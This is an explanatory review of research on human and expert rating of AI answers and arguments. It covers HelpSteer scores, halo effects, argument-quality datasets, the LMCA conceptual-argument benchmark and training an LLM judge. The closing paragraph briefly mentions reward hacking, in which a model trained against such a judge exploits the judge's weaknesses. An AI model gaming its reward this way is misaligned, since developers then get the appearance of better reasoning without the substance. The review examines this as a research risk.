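Nvidia collected separate scores on a much larger scale for the predecessors of HelpSteer3-Preference. For *HelpSteer*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) had about 200 contractors score 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The contractors were not specialists, but they had more training than most crowd raters. Each had passed an English assessment, taken a course and scored 35 sample answers as a test.

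The following year, *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used the same five dimensions to rate 21,362 answers. At least three contractors, from a pool of about 1,000, scored each answer. The table shows how closely each dimension correlated with helpfulness in the two datasets. The last column gives the final agreement between raters in HelpSteer2, measured by a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

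| Dimension | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

Correctness and helpfulness are so highly correlated partly because their definitions overlap. To get full marks for correctness in HelpSteer2, an answer had to be accurate, leave out no necessary details and complete any task in the request. An answer that does all of this is very likely to be helpful.

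The scores could still differ. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asked for a "Yes or No" answer on whether a paragraph contained any religious comments. "No" got 4 for both correctness and helpfulness, while "There are no religious comments in the paragraph" got 4 for correctness but 3 for helpfulness. In another example, a clearly written but false answer, which blamed eczema on a tainted body and soul, got 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence.

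Wang and colleagues take the weak correlation between helpfulness and verbosity as a sign that the raters were less influenced by wordiness. Helpfulness also had a low correlation with the number of characters, at 0.08. But both figures combine answers to different questions, so they could hide a consistent preference for length, as the averages from HH-RLHF could. Raters also scored verbosity relative to what the user would expect, so a long answer to a question that needed one could get a middling verbosity score.

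The correlation between coherence and helpfulness fell from 0.63 to 0.50 for a different reason. Newer models wrote most of the answers in HelpSteer2, and the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4. When nearly every answer scores high on coherence, the scores are little help in predicting which answers are helpful. The fall doesn't show that raters had become better at separating coherence from helpfulness.

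The agreement figures were calculated after heavy filtering. At first, agreement was 0.47 for both helpfulness and correctness, and only 0.17 for coherence. Wang and colleagues and their supplier clarified the guidelines, removed unreliable raters and kept the three sets of scores that agreed best for each answer. They eventually discarded about half of the annotations. Raters without this training and filtering would probably produce much noisier scores.

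### A correlation that is too high

A rough calculation suggests that the overlap between correctness and helpfulness involves shared errors as well as real quality. Any rating contains some random error, which limits how closely it can correlate with another rating. If individual raters agree at 0.79, and this figure is treated as the reliability of one rater's score, the average of three raters has a reliability of

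3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

In HelpSteer2, the average ratings for correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94. If raters' errors on the two scores were unrelated, the correlation would be about 0.92 even if correctness and helpfulness were the same quality, and lower if they were different. The higher correlation implies that raters who scored an answer too high for correctness also tended to score it too high for helpfulness.

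The difference between 0.92 and 0.94 is small, but choosing the three sets of scores that agreed best makes the raters look more reliable than they were, so the true limit is probably lower. If the published correlation used individual scores rather than averages, the limit would be only 0.79.

A halo effect would produce shared errors like these. But a rater who believes a false claim would also overrate the answer on both dimensions, since it is reasonable to rate a true answer as more helpful than a false one. The calculation can't distinguish between these explanations.

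*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports strong correlations between participants' ratings of fluency, factuality and helpfulness. But it compared each participant's average ratings across their conversations, and correlations between averages can arise simply because some people give high marks for everything.

### Telling a halo from a real connection

According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Cooper extended the term "halo effect" in 1981 to cover any correlation between two independent attributes. But in ordinary AI answers, strong models tend to be better at both fluency and reasoning, so even perfect raters would give correlated scores for the two.

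Researchers can vary reasoning and prose quality independently by planting errors. They write four versions of each answer, pairing sound or flawed reasoning with fluent or clumsy prose, and show each version equally often. The table shows invented scores, out of 5, that three kinds of rater might give for reasoning.

| Version | Raters who keep the qualities apart | Raters who miss the flaw | Raters with a halo effect |
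|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning, fluent prose | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Sound reasoning, clumsy prose | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Flawed reasoning, fluent prose | 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| Flawed reasoning, clumsy prose | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |

Raters who show a halo effect give the fluent version an extra point for reasoning, whether the argument is sound or flawed. Since fluency and soundness are unrelated in these answers, any correlation between fluency and reasoning scores must come from the raters.

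The raters who miss the flaw show no such correlation. If a researcher looks only at correlations, they seem as good as the raters who kept the qualities apart, but their reasoning scores are useless for finding bad arguments. A test of a rubric therefore has to check whether reasoning scores fall when the reasoning gets worse and whether they stay the same when only the prose changes.

The rewriting experiment in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* comes close to half of this design, because an LLM changed the prose of scientific passages and left the content largely alone. Raters preferred the rewritten versions for authenticity slightly more often than the originals, even though the researchers hadn't asked the LLM to improve authenticity. Raters also said that most qualities other than clarity were too subjective to judge easily.

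This preference might be a halo effect from clearer writing. But it isn't necessarily a mistake, because how authentic a passage seems can reasonably depend on its prose. A stronger test would use a quality that doesn't depend on the prose, such as whether a calculation is correct.

### Logic and persuasion in argument research

For arguments without a calculation to check, researchers distinguish cogency from effectiveness, a distinction similar to the one between substance and polish. Romberg, Maurer and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment*, explain that an argument is cogent if its premises are believable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to support it, and effective if it persuades its audience. Clear style, a suitable tone, good organisation, an impression of credibility and an appeal to emotion contribute to effectiveness.

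For example, someone might argue for a higher pension age by describing an uncle who loved working until he was 75. The story could be vivid and persuasive, but one person's experience is not enough to support a policy for everyone. A rater who keeps the dimensions apart should give the argument a good score for effectiveness and a poor one for cogency.

Effectiveness differs from polish, however. A sound argument may persuade people because it is sound, so even careful raters would give correlated scores for soundness and effectiveness. Asking raters separately about clarity or tone would make it easier to see whether the writing influenced their judgments of the logic.

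Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets on argument quality and found that effectiveness had attracted particular interest. In-house raters worked on 39 of the datasets, crowd workers on 27, and both on only five, which means that few projects are set up to compare the groups directly. The researchers could not tell how much crowd workers on those 27 datasets knew about judging arguments.

Only 24 of the 103 datasets include the raters' individual scores. Unlike published averages, these show whether a person who gives an argument an unusually high score for effectiveness also gives it an unusually high score for cogency, which makes them valuable for studying halo effects. Romberg and colleagues also want individual scores because they consider argument quality partly subjective and don't want averages to erase minority opinions that may be valid.

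Even specialists sometimes disagree about which quality a dataset measures. Two other researchers on the team repeated the first researcher's classification for ten papers. They agreed completely on which datasets covered cogency (a kappa of 1.0), but less well on effectiveness (0.73). Average agreement across all 23 categories was 0.52. A short label is therefore unlikely to be enough for crowd workers to tell the categories apart.

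### Crowd judgments without a second opinion

*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) describes how Gienapp and colleagues created the dataset Webis-ArgQuality-20 in 2020. Crowd workers compared pairs of arguments separately on logic, rhetoric and dialectic (an argument's ability to help resolve a disagreement). The researchers then used a Bradley-Terry model to rank the arguments on each dimension. The rankings are detailed, but they don't show how reliable the workers' judgments were.

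The dataset has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics and 13,952 comparisons, so each argument appears in about 22 of them. Having that many comparisons helps average out occasional careless choices, but it doesn't correct a shared tendency to mistake confident writing for good logic.

Only one worker judged each pair, so we can't tell how often two workers would have agreed. Gienapp and colleagues instead required workers to have had at least 95% of their earlier tasks approved. That screens out some careless workers but doesn't test whether the rest can tell a well-supported conclusion from a persuasive one.

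Ocampo and colleagues asked 12 LLMs to repeat the comparisons. The best, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, agreed moderately with the crowd (kappa = 0.49). Without a second human judgment for each pair, it is hard to know whether the model judged the arguments poorly or the crowd workers were inconsistent.

*Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) compared LLMs with experts and novices on detailed aspects of argument quality. People and LLMs agreed most on credibility, emotional appeal, appropriateness and global relevance (how much an argument helps to resolve the issue). Google's PaLM 2 reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.71 for the last two.

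Three of those four qualities are parts of effectiveness, and none is among the three parts of cogency. This suggests that people and models agree more easily on how an argument comes across than on whether its premises support its conclusion. These figures compare people with models, so they don't show whether the same is true of agreement among people.

### What developers can do with separate scores

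Even when dimensions influence one another, separate scores can show why people like an answer. In the first HelpSteer dataset, ratings of correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity together explained 73% of the variation in helpfulness ratings. A developer whose model scores badly can see whether raters are complaining about its facts or its clarity, which a single overall score would hide. The raters may still be mistaken, so their complaint is best treated as a reason to check the answers.

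Separate scores also let a developer penalise a style that raters have described without having to guess how much they liked it. For a reward model based on Llama 3 70B, Wang and colleagues combined predicted scores with these weights:

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence + 0.55 × complexity − 0.4 × verbosity

The minus sign means that the wordier of two answers gets less reward if their other predicted scores are the same. The researchers chose the weights that worked best on RewardBench, a set of test comparisons for reward models, so the formula shows how a developer can use separate scores but doesn't establish how much wordiness ought to count.

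The extra scores did not clearly improve a later reward model, which gives little reason to expect a large benefit from asking for more of them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained one version on helpfulness alone and another on all five dimensions. The helpfulness-only version scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the five-dimension version scored 92.4. The five-dimension version did slightly better on difficult chat comparisons, at 85.5 against 84.2.

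The contractors in HelpSteer2-Preference scored both answers on the separate dimensions before choosing the better one, but they did not agree closely on that choice either. Agreement was only 0.49 before filtering. When two answers had equal final helpfulness scores, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. They could see some differences in a direct comparison that were lost on the 5-point scale, but we can't tell from their choices whether those differences were in substance or style.

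With untrained raters, separate scores make style bias easier to identify but have not been shown to correct it. Wu and Aji's trial is the closest to a direct test because it used answers with known errors. Asking the crowd about accuracy separately brought no significant improvement.

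## Expert raters with a detailed rubric: judging arguments that have no answer key

Wu and Aji's experts penalised planted errors that their crowd raters barely noticed. Wu and Aji knew where the errors were, so they could check the ratings against an answer key. Many questions have no answer key, such as whether utilitarianism is the right moral theory or whether a plan for governing AI is wise. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the quality of reasoning on such questions, using expert raters and a rubric several pages long.

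They call these questions conceptual because the questions have no accessible right answer and no agreed method for finding one, but people can still make progress on them by arguing. They assume that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob objects that it conflicts with our intuitions about some cases, or that it breaks down when utilities are infinite. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that Bob's point about intuitions is more central, and that his point about infinity is irrelevant if Alice was only discussing finite cases.

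Each item in the dataset therefore pairs a position with a critique of it, and the experts rate the critique. The first version had 951 critiques of 442 positions, on topics such as ethics, politics, decision theory and AI safety. Language models wrote about half the critiques. The dataset is now a benchmark called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which measures how closely a model's ratings match the experts'.

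### Seven scores

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much it would hurt the position if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the critique states is true |
| Clarity | How precisely a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of the text contributes nothing to the argument |
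| Single issue | Whether the critique sticks to one point |
| Overall | How good the critique is, all things considered |

Centrality multiplied by strength gives the proportion of the position that the critique refutes. The rubric illustrates centrality with a position in which X and Y are independent, each has a 50% chance of being true, and either would make Z true, so Z is 75% likely. If X is false, the probability of Z falls by a third, to 50%, so an attack on X has a centrality of about 0.33. If the critique makes only half of the case against X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is about 0.17. Someone who held the position should then lower their estimate for Z by a sixth, from 75% to 62.5%.

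### Rules that limit the influence of style

The rubric's clarity score measures how well a patient reader can establish exactly what an argument claims, not how easy the argument is to read. A dense but rigorous proof can therefore score 1, while a vague paragraph should score low even if it reads smoothly. Cooper and colleagues included the score partly to deal with obfuscated arguments, which are so tangled that their flaws are hard to find.

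Confident wording does not raise a critique's strength score. Two critiques that give the same reasons get the same strength score, even if one concludes that a claim is wrong and the other only that it may not hold. Confidence can lower the correctness score, however, because the bolder conclusion may be false when the cautious one is true. Appeals to authority do not raise the strength score either. A critique scores 0 for strength if it points out that most philosophers reject a view but gives no reasons to reject it.

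Empty phrases count as dead weight. The rubric's example is the complaint that the position "doesn't engage with the nuanced complexities of the issue", in a critique that never explains what those complexities are. A critique isn't penalized on this score just for explaining a point at length. Rubrik's Cube, by contrast, fails explanations that aren't concise.

Extra objections that fail don't change the product of centrality and strength, so a critique with one good argument and nine bad ones gets about the same product as one with only the good argument, although its correctness is much lower. This stops raters from marking down a good argument because bad ones accompany it, but it gives longer critiques a small advantage. A writer who makes ten objections has more chances to include a good one, and the bad ones lower only the other scores.

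Raters start from the product and adjust it to get the overall score. Good writing and insight might raise a middling critique from 0.5 to about 0.6. A perfect refutation in unclear, rambling text full of errors might get only 0.5 instead of 1. A well-written critique that half refutes a position can therefore score higher than a badly written one that refutes it completely, though part of that penalty is for errors. A developer who wants to reward only reasoning could use the product instead of the overall score.

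### A clear critique that is wrong

One position claims to derive an "ought" from an "is", which many philosophers consider impossible. It argues as follows:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral obligation, an "ought", to marry Madeline.
2. Everything she believes is true.
3. So Bertie does have that obligation.

According to one critique, the argument is valid but doesn't bridge the gap, because premise 1 already contains an "ought". This critique is easy to understand but mistaken, because premise 1 only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Someone who thinks Bertie should stay single can accept the premise. The table compares the scores from three experts with those from Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model released in 2025 and since surpassed.

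| Score | Three experts | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Centrality | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Strength | 0.00, 0.00, 0.10 | 0.9 |
| Correctness | 0.20, 0.00, 0.00 | 1.0 |
| Clarity | 1.00, 1.00, 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Overall | 0.00, 0.00, 0.05 | 0.9 |

The experts gave the critique full marks for clarity but didn't let that raise its score for strength. Another critique of the same position opens in almost the same words but finds the "ought" in premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The experts all gave that critique 1.00 for strength and between 0.95 and 1.00 overall. The two critiques are very similar in style, so their scores must differ because of the reasoning.

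Claude Opus 4 acknowledged that premise 1 describes a belief, then said the premise "smuggles in normative content" and called this a well-known fallacy. Cooper and colleagues consider the mistake fairly typical of models, which often reach a wrong conclusion without much thought. Polish is unlikely to have caused the mistake, because the critique is only two plain sentences. The critique's resemblance to a familiar objection may have misled the model.

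### How closely the experts agreed

Four of the paper's five authors did nearly all the expert rating, with help from two colleagues. The paper doesn't define who counts as an expert. To test reliability, the four authors each rated the same 52 critiques of 19 positions without seeing one another's scores. One colleague rated the first 43 of these critiques and the other the first 23.

The researchers measured disagreement with a weighted sum of the differences between two sets of scores:

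gap = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue

Each term is the absolute difference on that score. If the reference rating for clarity is below 0.5, only clarity and the overall score count, with equal weight, because the other scores mean little when a rater can't tell what a critique means. For the mistaken critique about Aunt Dahlia, Claude Opus 4 differs from the main rater, Emery Cooper, by 0.73, while the other two experts differ from Cooper by 0.02 and 0.045.

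After rating the critiques individually, the experts discussed them in writing and for seven to eight hours over two meetings. They had agreed to change a score only for reasons to do with the critique itself, not just because others disagreed. The table shows how far various ratings of the 52 critiques were from the average of the experts' final ratings.

| Ratings | Average gap from the final average |
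|---|---|
| Individual experts before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual experts after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5, the best model tested | 0.169 |

The figures after discussion overstate how well the experts agree, because each expert's final scores are part of the average and people who have argued for hours are no longer independent. A comparison on 209 critiques that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated avoids this problem. Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5, the best model of 2025, so the experts agreed with each other noticeably better than the model agreed with Cooper.

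Before the discussion, Cooper rechecked most of her ratings in the test, which cut her gap from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult LLM judges' ratings, but the team felt that rereading helped much more. Many errors in a first rating may therefore be oversights that one person can correct by rereading, which would help anyone who can't afford a panel. However, Cooper's final scores also helped set the standard.

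Most large disagreements arose because raters read a position or critique differently, or expected different amounts of detail in a refutation. Raters also misjudged how much of a critique was correct when they estimated it by eye, but these disagreements were usually easy to settle. In at least one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was right still agreed closely on its strength. This supports the premise that people can judge an argument without settling the question it is about.

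Three disagreements remained large. In one, the raters still found each other's interpretations implausible. Another was about a critique of the claim that only interference by others can reduce people's freedom, so poverty doesn't. The critique compared a person born without legs to one whose government removed their legs at birth, and argued that it would be odd to call only the second unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78, mainly because they found the example more compelling than Cooper did.

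The last was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, if necessary by relocating households. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have taken this objection into account, and their overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

Cooper's low score on the example about legs matters because most critiques have only her rating. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset has grown to 560 positions, 1,461 arguments against them and 2,140 ratings. Cooper rated all but 16 of the arguments. If she finds an intuition weaker than most experts would, there is usually no second rating to compare with hers.

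The benchmark score is now the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average overall ratings, multiplied by 100, according to the research group Epoch AI. The team estimates from the experts' agreement that ideal ratings would reach a correlation of only about 0.85, because the experts' ratings are noisy. Even an ideal judge would therefore account for only about 72% (0.85 squared) of the variation in the recorded scores. The estimate assumes that the experts' errors are unrelated. If the experts all share a taste for a certain style, a judge with the same taste could score higher than one without it.

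### Two scores that blur together

The experts could not reliably separate a critique's centrality from its strength. Suppose a critique says that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails an extremely important test for voting systems. Suppose it does fail the test, but the test isn't really important. One rater may think the critique targets the claim that approval voting passes every important test, so the target is central but the attack is weak. Another may think it targets the claim that approval voting passes this particular test, so the attack succeeds completely but the target hardly matters.

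Both readings are reasonable and lead to the same product. In the first, centrality might be 1 and strength 0.2, and in the second the reverse, so the product is 0.2 either way. Something similar happened with a real critique of approval voting. One rater gave it 0.50 for centrality and 0.67 for strength, and another gave it 0.34 and 0.94. The products are 0.34 and 0.32, and both raters gave it 0.35 overall.

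Cooper and colleagues therefore compare raters and models only on the product of the two scores. They kept both scores in the rubric because thinking about them separately helped raters reach a judgment and understand one another's. Both scores concern substance, so confusing them is a different problem from letting good prose raise the score for reasoning. But it shows that even experts who discuss a rubric at length can't always keep its dimensions apart when the text doesn't settle which one a fault belongs to.

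### Expert ratings in other trials

Other teams have found only moderate agreement between experts, even on yes-or-no questions. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, two experts checked whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each criterion in an expert-written rubric. Their kappa was 0.589 over 101 tasks. Two of the three LLM judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.603 and 0.605), and the third did slightly worse (0.535).

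LLM judges seem to have more trouble matching experts on subjective criteria. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared LLM judges with the majority view of three experts on 100 samples. The judges agreed with that majority 78% to 84% of the time about which output met the requirements better, but only 50% to 66% of the time on "Clear Execution". These figures don't show how well the experts agreed among themselves.

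Experts may also distinguish between criteria more than crowd raters do. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared ratings of summaries for coherence, consistency, relevance and fluency. The crowd's most common score was 4 on every criterion, while the experts' varied by criterion. On consistency, the crowd's median rating had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.35 against the experts, which is worse than chance. An LLM judge, Google's Gemma 3, reached 0.65.

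Alpha can be negative even when the crowd and the experts rank the summaries in the same order, for example if the experts give nearly every summary a 5 and the crowd gives most of them a 4. On fluency, both the crowd and the LLM judges had negative agreement with the experts. Fluency might seem to be the quality that untrained readers can judge best, so it would be useful to know whether the groups ranked the summaries differently or only used the scale differently.

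A more precise rubric doesn't guarantee better judgments. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the parts of a rubric that caused the most disagreement among five LLM judges. On a set of summaries, agreement among the judges (measured by alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) found that much of the agreement between LLM judges came from sharing a rubric's structure, and that the judges often based their scores on the same surface features. Both studies tested models, so they are only indirect evidence about human experts.

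### Training a judge on the experts' ratings

The LMCA team has used its ratings to train an LLM judge, which offers indirect evidence about style. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), the team started with Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model, and asked it to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The model gives each digit a probability, and its rating is the average of the digits weighted by these probabilities. Training shifted the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, so small errors were penalised less than large ones.

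The team repeated the training on five splits of the data and tested each version on critiques it had not seen. On average, training closed about half of the gap between the original model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. Most of the improvement was on weak critiques. The table for one of the five splits shows how the model rated critiques that the expert scored at 0.1 or lower.

| Worthless critiques | Number | Average rating before training | Rated 0.9 or higher before training | Rated 0.9 or higher after training |
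|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a model | 58 | 0.72 | 29% | 0% |
| Written by a person | 42 | 0.62 | 10% | 0% |

The untrained model badly overrated both human-written and model-written critiques. It gave the human-written ones an average of 0.62 when the expert had scored them near zero, so most of its error had little to do with who wrote the critiques. It overrated the model-written ones even more, which might be due to their fluent, confident style, as the team suggests.

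But the comparison is unfair because of how these critiques got into the dataset. To get some of the model-written ones, the team generated a large number, had its best LLM judges rate them all, and kept many on which the judges disagreed, along with some the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly. This makes the worthless model-written critiques in the dataset more likely than average to fool an LLM judge, whatever their style. The team thinks this effect is fairly weak and notes that the selection didn't target Qwen, but can't say how much of the difference the effect explains. The difference is also only about 17 critiques against 4.

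After training, the judge could have been marking down anything that sounded like a model wrote it. To test this, the team had it rate rewritten versions of the critiques. The trained judge kept its advantage over the untrained model, which suggests that it had learned more than the wording of bad critiques. Both the trained judge and the untrained model gave the rewritten critiques nearly the same ratings as the originals. If the untrained model was responding to style, it must have been responding to features that the rewriting preserved.

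That is quite possible, because a paraphrase can change every sentence and still be fluent and confident. A harder test would be to rewrite the fluent critiques in clumsy prose and the clumsy ones in fluent prose. The team also had critiques translated into Mandarin, which removes English phrasing but may preserve tone and structure. In two of the five divisions, the trained judge did worse than the original model on the translations. The team suspects it stopped training too soon, because quadrupling the training time in one division cut the ranking error on translated critiques from 0.0835 to 0.0547, compared with 0.0980 for the original model.

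### Whether style influences the experts

Except in some early ratings, the experts weren't shown who had written a critique, but Cooper and colleagues admit that the experts could often tell when it was an LLM. Model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the team wrote, in a distinctive style, are almost always strong. These differences may entirely reflect the quality of the arguments, but experts might also read machine-sounding prose less charitably because they expect a weak argument, and look harder for the point when they recognise a colleague's writing.

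*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026), an outside study that used LMCA to test models as raters, avoids part of this problem. It scored models on up to 747 critiques, all written by people, so a model could not do well just by spotting machine prose. But it compared models with a single reference rater, so a model that favored the same writing style as that person would still have an advantage.

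Expertise can also make raters too generous. Cooper and colleagues describe vague critiques that hint at a good objection the rater already knows. The rater then has to decide whether the critique really makes that objection or only seems to. A reader who didn't know the objection couldn't read it into the critique. Some LLM critiques make a correct point, apparently by accident, and then reveal a misunderstanding of it.

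A moderate style bias would be hard to spot in individual scores. When two raters both put a critique's strength in the middle of the scale and differed by less than 0.3, they sometimes couldn't find a concrete reason for the difference. An undeserved bonus of 0.1 for good prose would be too small to distinguish from that noise, and would show up only in the average of many critiques.

The team hasn't reported giving experts the same critique in both plain and polished prose. The rewriting test used an LLM judge, so it can't show whether the experts' scores would have changed. The rubric's rules on confidence and empty phrases are sensible, but how well raters follow them is unknown.

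Some experts seem to become more demanding with experience. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised philosophical answers and gave interviews. As they became more familiar with generative AI, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuine philosophical thinking. They may have learned to discount polish, and they may also have raised their standards because a machine could now meet the old ones.

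### The cost of expert ratings

Rating a short critique of a short position takes an expert about 5 to 15 minutes, and longer texts take more time. At that rate, LMCA's 2,140 ratings would have taken roughly 180 to 535 hours even if every text were short. The discussions for the reliability test took more time per critique. If four to six people attended all seven or eight hours of meetings, they spent a combined 28 to 48 hours on 52 critiques, or about half an hour to an hour on each.

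That is practical for a benchmark but not for most preference data. Nvidia's contractors scored 21,362 answers for HelpSteer2, with at least three people per answer. At ten minutes per score sheet, the same job would take about 10,700 hours, or more than five years of full-time work for one person. It would also need people able to judge every topic.

Even a small number of expert ratings may still be useful. The judge-training study used only about 343 rated critiques in one of its divisions, and the team believes longer training would improve the results further. Cooper and colleagues also rate new critiques without any training, by giving an LLM the rubric and the existing rated critiques of the same position. They say its ratings are fairly accurate.

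Either kind of judge could serve as a reward model for training other models to reason. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* calls this a natural next step but predicts that a major challenge will be reward hacking, in which a model exploits the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better.
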